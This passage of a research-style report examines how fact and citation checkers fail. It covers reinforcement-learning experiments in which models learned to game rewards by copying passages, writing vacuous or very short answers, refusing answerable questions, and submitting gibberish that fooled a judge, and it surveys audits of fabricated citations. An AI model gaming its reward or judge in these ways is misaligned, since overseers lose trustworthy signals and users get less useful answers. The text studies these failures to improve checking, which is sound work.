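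| Matches, but the match disappears after a change | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Does not match | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A match that disappears completely still gets a score closer to that of a sound match than to that of no match. A developer worried about evasion would want a heavier penalty.

Removing the strongest evidence for a claim is a good test for planted documents. If only one page reports that the records conflict, removing that page leaves the claim unsupported. But many true claims also have only one source. For example, only the register gives the length of the bridge's span, so the test would mark that claim as fragile too. A checker could apply the test only to claims that should have several sources, such as reports of disagreement, or search again when a claim loses its support.

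Matching items rather than whole statements leaves a larger gap. In "It has never closed for repairs", the only items to match are the bridge and the repairs. A page about the cost of repairs to the bridge contains both but does not establish that the bridge stayed open. The claim depends on "never closed", which is not a name, a number or a noun phrase. The method therefore also needs a judge that checks whole claims.

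Jia and colleagues use these scores mainly to train a language model, which then checks answers alone. They report an AUC-ROC of 87.89% with Llama 2 13B, a good result on ordinary answers. But the trained model does not repeat the four changes when it checks a new answer, so only a test with deliberately altered text can show whether it has learned to resist them.

Running the changes at the time of checking would protect more directly, and a checker could also test rewordings of the claim. Requiring every version to pass makes evasion harder but causes more false rejections, as requiring every subclaim to pass does. Claims with conflicting verdicts could go to a stronger judge or a person instead of all being blocked.

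## What models learn when a checker is the reward

A model in training produces varied outputs, and the training process reinforces whichever ones score well. If a checker supplies the score, the model can learn to exploit gaps that nobody has noticed, whereas a person rewording a text to get it past the checker has to think of the changes.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high score, or reward, more likely. Most of the experiments below use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the training program samples several answers, has the checker score them, and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The direction and size of the adjustment for answer $i$, called its advantage, is

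$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes four answers about the Ostrey Bridge, and the reward is the share of sentences that the sources support.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The original four sentences | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same four claims in other words | 0.75 | 0 |
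| Three sentences copied from the county archive page | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Four sentences, two of them unsupported | 0.50 | −1.41 |

The third answer differed from the others by leaving out the unsupported repairs claim, which is an improvement, and by copying its text, which may not be. GRPO reinforces both changes equally because it uses a single reward for the whole answer.

### Why copying pays

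In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a small checking model rated as supported. They called a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that also appeared in the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

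Copied sentences fail checks less often than authored ones. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, and the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. On a different dataset, human labelers found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

The effect on the reward follows from simple arithmetic. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker supports. Then

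$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Copying more raises the reward whenever the checker supports a larger share of copied sentences ($s_c$) than of sentences the model writes itself ($s_a$). If the checker supports 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the model's own, raising the copied share from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the reward from 0.860 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

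These sentences, like the copied passage in ALCE's tests, are not evasions. The result is still reward hacking, because the model writes fewer reliable sentences when the developer wanted more.

The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, first with plain GRPO and then with two common safeguards. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text. The table also gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, meaning that the checker accepts them from the question alone, without evidence.

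| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Exact match | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 45.5% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 27.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 41.8% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 20.2% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

After plain GRPO, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying explains only part of the higher reward, because an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 96% on average at the untrained model's support rates, and the trained model reached 98.9%. The rest presumably came from writing less, since a 14-word answer has little room for an unsupported claim. Such short answers also hold little information, and the model lost well over a third of the expected answers.

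Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut under the same reward. It hardly copied and instead wrote stock sentences, most often saying that a film was made or a song was released. Its answers averaged under eight words and earned a reward of 99.8%, with an exact match of 0.5%. The arithmetic shows that copying is rewarded, but not which shortcut a particular model will find first.

### Penalties that move the problem

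A KL penalty reduces the model's reward as the probabilities it gives to words move away from their original values. The penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions and wrote more vacuous sentences.

The copy penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set its strength to $s_c - s_a$, which was 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. Many of these refusals probably also count toward the high vacuous share, because the checker seems to accept a sentence declining to answer even when it sees only the question. Many of the refusals were wrong. Across the models and question sets in the study, a judge model found that the passages answered at least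 part of the question in 47.2% of refusals by models trained with the copy penalty.

Switching to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, didn't prevent copying either. When training favoured the answer with more support, the share of copied words rose to 53.4%. It still rose to 44.9% when both answers in every pair copied about equally.

Each penalty reduces the reward for one shortcut and leaves the others open. GRPO adds a second problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the advantage of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues calculated how this would affect sentences in samples from the untrained models. Of the sentences whose probability it would change, GRPO would reinforce 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and 75.5% of the authored, informative and supported ones. Because the rates for copied and good sentences are so similar,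 this signal can't teach a model to prefer the good ones.

### Credit for each sentence

Their repair, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores sentences separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- fewer than half of its words are copied
- the checker does not accept it from the question alone
- the checker accepts it from the passages

For a sentence $y_s$, a question $q$ and passages $P$, the credit is

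$$r_s = \mathbb{1}[c(y_s) < \tfrac12]\;\,\mathbb{1}[g(y_s,q) < \tfrac12]\;\,\phi(g(y_s,P)), \qquad \phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln \frac12}\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is the share of copied words, and $g$ is the checker's probability that a text supports the sentence. The last factor, $\phi$, gives more credit when the checker is more confident. A probability of 0.5 earns nothing, 0.75 earns 0.58, 0.9 earns 0.85 and certainty earns 1.

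The program then compares each sentence's credit with that of every other sentence sampled for the question, including those in other answers. Suppose the question is when the Ostrey Bridge opened, and the model has produced only these four sentences.

| Sentence | Test it fails | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence copied from the archive page | Copying | 0 | −0.58 |
| "The Ostrey Bridge opened." | Vacuity | 0 | −0.58 |
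| "It has never closed for repairs." | Support | 0 | −0.58 |
| "The bridge dates from 1931." | None (probability 0.9) | 0.85 | +1.73 |

A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in the group, and that advantage is negative if another sentence earns credit. A copied sentence therefore no longer benefits from appearing in a good answer.

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. The next table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five sets. All trained versions used the same KL penalty. The sentence reward scores each sentence for support but omits the copying and vacuity tests. Gemma-4-31B judged which authored sentences were unsupported, and a different checker counted the supported ones. Neither model was used in training.

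| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

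The model trained with the copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because it rarely answers, so the first column means little without the second. Authored-Sentence Credit improved both columns in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The median error rate fell by 38%, and the median number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. Two judge models that compared whole answers rated those from models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit about equal to those from the untrained models.

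Human annotators found a smaller improvement than Gemma's automatic scoring showed. They labelled one authored sentence from each version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 250 questions, and the share without support fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a relative drop of 25%. In Gemma's scoring of the same model and question set, the share fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative drop of 38%. The samples differ, but the automatic figures may overstate the benefit.

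Another limit of the method is that its copying test compares words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. Even so, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. None of the three tests checks for repetition, so a model could presumably earn credit by restating one supported fact in several sentences. There is no sign that this happened, since the trained models' answers covered slightly more of the points in the reference answers than the original models' answers did.

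A more practical concern is that the credit never rewards declining to answer, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. On those questions, Gemma usually preferred the refusal. A system that must decline when its sources lack an answer would need a separate reward for declining.

### Short answers and irrelevant facts

Rewarding a model for factual precision gives it a reason to write less. An answer with a single correct claim scores 100%, the same as an answer with 50 correct claims, and is much easier to write. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports this effect in training experiments at Meta. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to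 17.5.

For reinforcement learning, they built a reward with separate terms for precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. A language model decides whether the answer beats the reference. The table shows the effect of each term, averaged over six test sets. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

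| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

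In this comparison, the precision term did not make answers less detailed, possibly because of its formula. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an answer with only one claim scores 0.5 when that claim is correct, while an answer with nine claims, all correct, scores 0.9. The term therefore favours longer answers when accuracy is equal.

The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term raised precision further but made the answers less useful. The relevance term corrected this, unless the weight on detail was high. A high weight on detail also raised the number of unsupported claims per answer, which matters if a single unsupported claim can block an answer.

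Both the training and the final test used VeriScore, with different models running its steps, and no people checked the results. Some of the gain in precision could therefore be specific to VeriScore.

Other repairs also balance one measure against another. A model rewarded only for how much of the required content it covers can add plenty of poor material without losing reward. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this by combining coverage with precision, the share of statements that are both correct and necessary, in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, an answer with perfect precision that covers a tenth of the content would score only 18%, so a high score requires both. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for length. A length penalty discourages padding, but combined with a precision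 reward it could push a model further towards short answers.

### Exploits that appeared during training

Besides exploiting what a reward leaves out, as with copying and brevity, a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A set of rules first compared each response with the correct answer, and a small language model then rechecked any response the rules rejected.

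They then fine-tuned this second judge to recognise correct answers better. Its precision on the difficult cases rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it was worse as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers did not rise and later fell steeply. The model had learned, without being shown how, to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted. These answers resemble the empty ones that Zhao and colleagues used to test judges after a similar collapse in training.

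The judge was already vulnerable before it was fine-tuned. In separate tests, the original judge accepted 23.6% of answers consisting of empty symbols, and the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5%. Yet training a model against the original judge produced no visible exploit. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was too weak to find one. If so, a training run with no visible exploit shows only that this particular model did not find a gap, and a stronger model might.

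A third judge, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without first reasoning in text. It accepted 0.2% of the empty-symbol answers, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. These results support using such judges for mathematics. A judge that checks whether a passage supports a claim could behave differently, because it has to read passages as well as compare answers.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports another case in which an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated text that overwhelmed the judge. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit.

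### A reward for citations that exist

A student project at Stanford shows what happens when a reward is hard to fool but measures only part of what the reader needs. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite real papers in medical answers. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|},$$

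where $N$ is the number of references, $k$ is the number of sentences without a citation, and $|S|$ is the total number of sentences. An answer with no references scored −1, so the model could not avoid the penalty for fabrication by citing nothing.

The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the model cited 71% more real ones. It also cited well-known journals more often and stopped attaching a DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, to most references, which makes sense because an invented DOI often leads to a different paper.

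This habit backfired on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes. The original model had cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward could not distinguish relevant papers from irrelevant ones because it never compared a paper with the question or the claim. The model also had no search tool, so it had not consulted any of the papers it cited. The reward covered only one of the four questions about a citation, whether the source exists.

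Goyal checked for several kinds of reward hacking, such as reusing the same references and crowding citations into a sentence, and found none. The increase in references that exist seems real, though it rests on 40 test questions and one training run. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training still did better, with 68.5% of its references fabricated.

### What the experiments establish

Training experiments can show that a reward caused a change, while observing a finished model can't. Researchers start from the same model, keep the data and settings fixed, and vary only the reward. The main weakness is that many of these comparisons use only one run per reward, and runs can differ by chance.

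*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case, because the researchers could calculate the correct score exactly. A security program allowed or blocked requests, and their model explained each decision by naming the features of the request behind it. The researchers could compute every smallest set of features sufficient to settle each decision.

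One group of models trained on the exact score, and another trained on a flawed reward that tested only whether the named features were sufficient. Naming extra features never lowers the flawed reward, much as citing every available page never lowers citation recall. The true quality of the explanations rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 with the exact score, but fell to 0.667 with the flawed reward, even as that reward reached 0.940. One explanation late in training named eight features when three had settled the decision.

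The flawed reward also did worse than the exact one in all ten replications, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the damage varied too much to predict. Arunkumar and colleagues had found the weakness before training by testing the flawed reward on pairs of explanations with known scores. It scored the worse explanation higher about 21% of the time. A developer can test a citation checker the same way, using pairs of answers that people have already ranked.

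All these experiments used small open models, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of model size. The researchers trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer against a list of criteria. At intervals, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that three frontier models all rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

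A stronger judge made a large difference. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on the medical questions. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, most often crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or accepting an answer that only matched the topic. A support judge that made the first mistake would pass "Its main span is 214 metres long; it has never closed for repairs" even if the source confirmed only the length.

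The small-model results show which incentives a reward creates, but not how strongly a frontier model would respond to them. A more accurate model makes fewer errors in its own sentences, so copying adds less to its reward. In the ASQA samples, the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ was 18.5 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 11.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. But a more capable model may also find exploits that a weaker one misses.

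Outsiders also can't show that a particular product learned its faults this way, because they can't retrain it with a different reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studies fabricated citations in released models, so it has to rely on auditing the citations afterwards.

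## Citations in released models and deployed tools: what audits find

An audit collects the output of a finished model or product and counts the faults. It can show how common a fault is, as measured by a particular checker, but not what in the training caused it or whether anyone intended it. Nobody in the audits below was trying to get a false claim past a checker, so the faults that checkers miss are ordinary errors or patterns learned in training.

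### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, by Zain Naboulsi, goes further than most audits by comparing versions of the same models from successive stages of training. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine, and are split into three equal groups, or cells.

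| Cell | What the question asks for | What an honest model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Known-real | A well-known work | Cite it |
| Obscure-but-real | A real work that few others cite | Cite it, or admit to not knowing it |
| Unanswerable | A work that does not exist | Decline to cite anything |

Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of models, answered without a search tool. Four came from each of three model families, which were Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The first checkpoint in each family is the base model, which has only learned to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The second checkpoint has been trained to imitate example answers, and the third has also been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The fourth is the finished model.

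Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. On the obscure questions, an estimated 4.8% of answers from base models were fabricated, compared with 56.7% from finished models. The base models' share was low because they seldom cited anything, not because they were more careful. Only 5.3% of answers from OLMo 2's base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% from the finished model.

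A second experiment varied only the prompt for each model, so it can show the prompt's causal effect. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation across all three cells.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| The question and a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change in percentage points | −8.3 | +39.5 |

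The two changes differ by 47.8 points, the largest effect in the study. A request for citations might simply produce longer answers with more room for references, so Naboulsi added a control prompt that asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of those answers. Length therefore accounts for about 11 points of the rise, and the request for citations accounts for the other 28.

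Naboulsi later added three checkpoints. The rise in post-trained models stayed almost the same, and the difference between post-trained and base models was 41.5 points. But the fall among base models did not hold for one of the additions, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations.

The main registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. Fabrication rose by similar amounts on the obscure and well-known questions. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve checkpoints, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

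Naboulsi also tested whether a preference model that never looks up a source would favour the models that fabricate more. The preference model considered the number of citations, their format, the plausibility of the authors, and the plausibility of the venues. On 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it preferred the post-trained answer to the base one 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, so Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards a higher number of citations.

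The evidence that the other features hardly matter is thin. Of the 904 pairs with equal citation counts, 856 were ties, presumably because in most of them neither answer cited anything. The post-trained answer won 38 of the remaining 48. The preference model was also trained on Tülu 3 answers, half of them post-trained, and the study mentions no human ratings of those answers. The study shows that a reward for citing more would favour post-trained models, but not that their developers used such a reward.

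### Two explanations for the rise

Reward hacking would explain these results if post-training favoured answers that looked well sourced and nobody checked the sources. An invented citation would then receive as much reward as a real one. The preference model's behaviour fits this account, but the failed prediction counts against the more specific version that Naboulsi registered.

Instruction-following also explains the results. Post-trained models follow prompts better, and a model that follows a request for two citations when it can't look any up will invent them. The length control does not rule this out, because it tests only the effect of length.

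Most of the increase had appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. Reward hacking in the strict sense can't explain that part, although the examples might have favoured text that looked well sourced.

According to Naboulsi, researchers could test whether the reward or instruction-following explains the fabrication by changing the reward during training. They could train three copies of one model with the same data and prompts, rewarding the first for every citation, the second only for citations that exist, and the third without regard to citations. If fabrication rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the cause, but if it rose equally in the first and third, instruction-following would be the better explanation.

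Naboulsi found that a simple classifier using Tülu 3 8B's internal activations separated fabricated citations from real ones well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.886. But a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones did no better than chance on the same citations. Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows which citations are fake, and the study is not evidence of deception.

### What the study's own checker got wrong

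Naboulsi's pipeline for labelling citations is itself a checker, and it made errors. It looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, then labelled it real, fabricated or unverifiable. Naboulsi also labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing the pipeline's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 23 of the 50 (46%).

Naboulsi labeled 44 of the 50 as real, so at least 21 of the 27 disagreements must have been over real works that the program failed to confirm. A program that finds no matching record can't distinguish an invented paper from a real one missing from its databases.

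In a second stage, a language model with web search re-examined every citation the program had not confirmed. This raised agreement to 96%, though calling every citation real would have scored 88% on the same sample. On a harder sample of 150 citations, which contained many more fabrications, the full pipeline's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real.

When the second-stage judge ruled that a citation the program had missed was real, it was usually right, including in 43 of 45 cases in the harder sample. But the judge was not given the citations that the program had accepted, and 8 of the 20 that Naboulsi checked were fabricated. These false acceptances were much rarer in a pilot on a single Claude model, where the judge disagreed with only 4.3% of the program's acceptances. A checker that works on one model's citations may therefore fail on another's.

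The pre-registered plan required action if this rate exceeded 8%, so Naboulsi had the judge examine another 6,852 accepted citations, and it classed 26.8% of them as fabricated. Correcting for this raised the gap between asking for citations and asking for length from 12.6 to 28.4 points, because wrongly accepted references were most common in answers to the citation request. The conclusion is the same with or without the correction, but the checker's errors had hidden more than half of the effect.

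The judge had faults of its own that this correction could not remove:

- It was wrong in 12 of the 60 sampled cases where it called a citation fabricated.
- It could not search the case-law database that the program used, so it may have confirmed a case's name without checking the volume and page.
- Partway through the run, the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. The share never fell back.
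- Its instructions told it not to consider whether a source supported the claim, so it could not detect real papers cited for things they do not say.

Naboulsi was also the only person who labelled citations by hand, so the differences between models and prompts are more reliable than the absolute rates.

### References that look complete

A prompt can also make fabrication more likely by narrowing the works a model may cite. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026), four models without search tools wrote paragraphs with reference lists in response to 144 questions. Each question came with five versions of the instructions, including one that limited the publication dates, one that asked for a broad survey of the field, one that told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and one that combined all three.

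The table shows the share of the 17,443 resulting citations that a program matched to a real work.

| Model | No constraint | Date limit | Survey | No claim of memorised documents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

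The date limit made the citations worse than any other single constraint did, even though at most 2.7% of the citations in any test fell outside the permitted years. A checker that looked only for complete references with acceptable dates would pass nearly all of them. The date ranges all ended in 2025, so the models may have known few papers that recent. The results apply to older models answering from memory, not to current products with web search.

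The program compares a citation with the closest records it can find and calculates

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

where $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure how well the title, authors, year and venue match. A score of at least 0.85 counts as existing, a score from 0.60 up to 0.85 as unresolved, and anything lower as fabricated. A citation with the right title, year and venue but completely wrong authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved. One with the right title and authors, a year that is off by one and a completely wrong venue scores 0.875 and passes.

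In a sample of 100 citations, the program matched human labels on 75. Of the 32 citations it accepted, 31 were real. Of the 35 it could not resolve, people judged 16 fabricated and four real, and could not decide about the other 15. A tool that let unresolved citations through would pass many fabrications, but blocking them would also reject some real works.

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built a checker that treats wrong details and invented papers as separate faults. It searches scholarly databases for the closest real work, then has a language model score the match from 0 to 10. Two cut-offs divide the scores into exact matches, minor errors and major errors. To guard against invented references with working links, a second model reviews any case where an identifier leads to a real paper with a different title.

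Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 real physics citations, left 356 unchanged, and had GPT-4o-mini corrupt the rest. On the test portion, CiteCheck's F1 score was 98.3% for invented papers but only 81.7% for real papers with altered details. A wrong year or author can look much like an acceptable difference in formatting. CiteCheck still outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, with an overall accuracy of 88.9% compared with 83.2%.

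Since one model produced all the errors, the benchmark may not represent the mistakes that other models make. About 85% of the original references pointed to a single preprint server, which makes them easier to look up than books or court cases. CiteCheck does not test whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long cited reports, usually link to real and relevant pages. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, those pages did not always support the facts they were cited for, and more searching made this worse. When they raised the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of factual checks that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages.

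Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. With more pages to combine, a model may attach a fact to the wrong one. Another possible explanation is that their parser applies each citation to the uncited sentences before it. If longer research led the models to write more of their own synthesis between citations, some of those sentences would fail the check even though the citation was never meant to cover them. Having people mark what each citation was meant to support in a sample of reports would distinguish between the two explanations.

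The audit also seems smaller than its reported 130 queries. Every model's success rate is a multiple of 1/30, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which fits 30 queries per model better than 130. If each model received 30 queries, the figures for Pixtral Large, which succeeded 16.7% of the time, come from only five reports.

Working out what a citation is meant to support is difficult in academic writing too. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes claim normalisation, which rewrites a sentence before a checker searches the cited paper for evidence. It identifies three problems with the original sentence: it may include ideas that the source was never meant to support, describe the findings from a different perspective, or combine several claims.

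Consider this invented sentence: "Old crossings attract visitors, and Lind (2004) reports that the Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931 and has never closed for repairs, so other towns should copy it." Normalisation takes three steps:

1. Keep only the part that the citation covers, which removes the remarks about visitors and other towns.
2. Make the cited study the subject, so that "Lind (2004) reports" becomes "The study reports".
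3. State every remaining claim in one sentence, joined by "and".

The result is "The study reports that the Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931 and that it has never closed for repairs." The checker must now find evidence for two claims, and evidence for the opening date does not support the claim about repairs.

He and colleagues tested this on 1,444 citations from information science, which three experts had labelled as accurate, a minor error or a major error. They compared their full method, which also uses a language model to select the evidence, with the usual approach of searching for the raw sentence. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, rose with all 18 classifiers. The average gain was 12% for smaller specialised models and 10% for generative language models, mostly because of better evidence.

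The first step could also hide an error. It removes generalisations that it attributes to the citing author, but overgeneralising from a source is one of the errors the method is meant to find. Suppose the sentence had ended "which shows that bridges of this type never need repairs". A normaliser might remove that clause as the author's own addition, and it would then go unchecked. Checking every removed clause separately, and requiring each to have its own support, would close this gap.

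### Errors that are easy to confirm, and omissions

AI medical scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The notes don't contain citations, but checking them also means comparing a text with its source, here a transcript. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements.

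This panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those names and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained an error. The share of proposed errors that the panel confirmed varied widely by type.

| Type of error | Proposed | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
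| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A judge can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. In one consultation, the clinician allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose. To confirm an omission, a judge must first decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note, and reasonable people can disagree. The rates therefore reflect how easy each type of error is to prove rather than how often it occurs.

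To see why the panel had rejected so many omissions, Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of them. The model judged that 65% concerned facts that were unimportant or that the note did not need, and that in another 25% the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. It considered 7.5% wrongly rejected, but a physician who reviewed those cases agreed with the panel.

The reviewer's instructions had a much larger effect. The panel's models had to reject any proposed error they defensibly could. Fox and colleagues gave 1,295 of the proposed errors to one of the same models and told it instead to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The gap between types of error also narrowed considerably, so omissions are hard to confirm partly because of the standard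 of proof.

An instruction that demands strong proof of an error makes a panel more likely to accept faulty text, which is the risk that matters for evasion. Two clinicians examined 13 reported errors that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine. They also upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they reviewed. Thirteen cases are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that the panel let real errors through.

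One confirmed error would get past a checker that looks only for matching words. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose an arm brace. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as part of the treatment. The transcript mentions the splint, so a judge that reads only that line, and not the next, would accept the claim.

A more basic problem is that citation checkers miss omissions, because they check only the sentences in an answer. Suppose a user asks whether a delivery lorry can use the Ostrey Bridge. The county archive page gives the bridge's opening date, names the river and states that the bridge is closed to lorries. An answer that gives only the date and the river would pass with a factual precision of 100%, but it could send the driver to a bridge the lorry can't cross.

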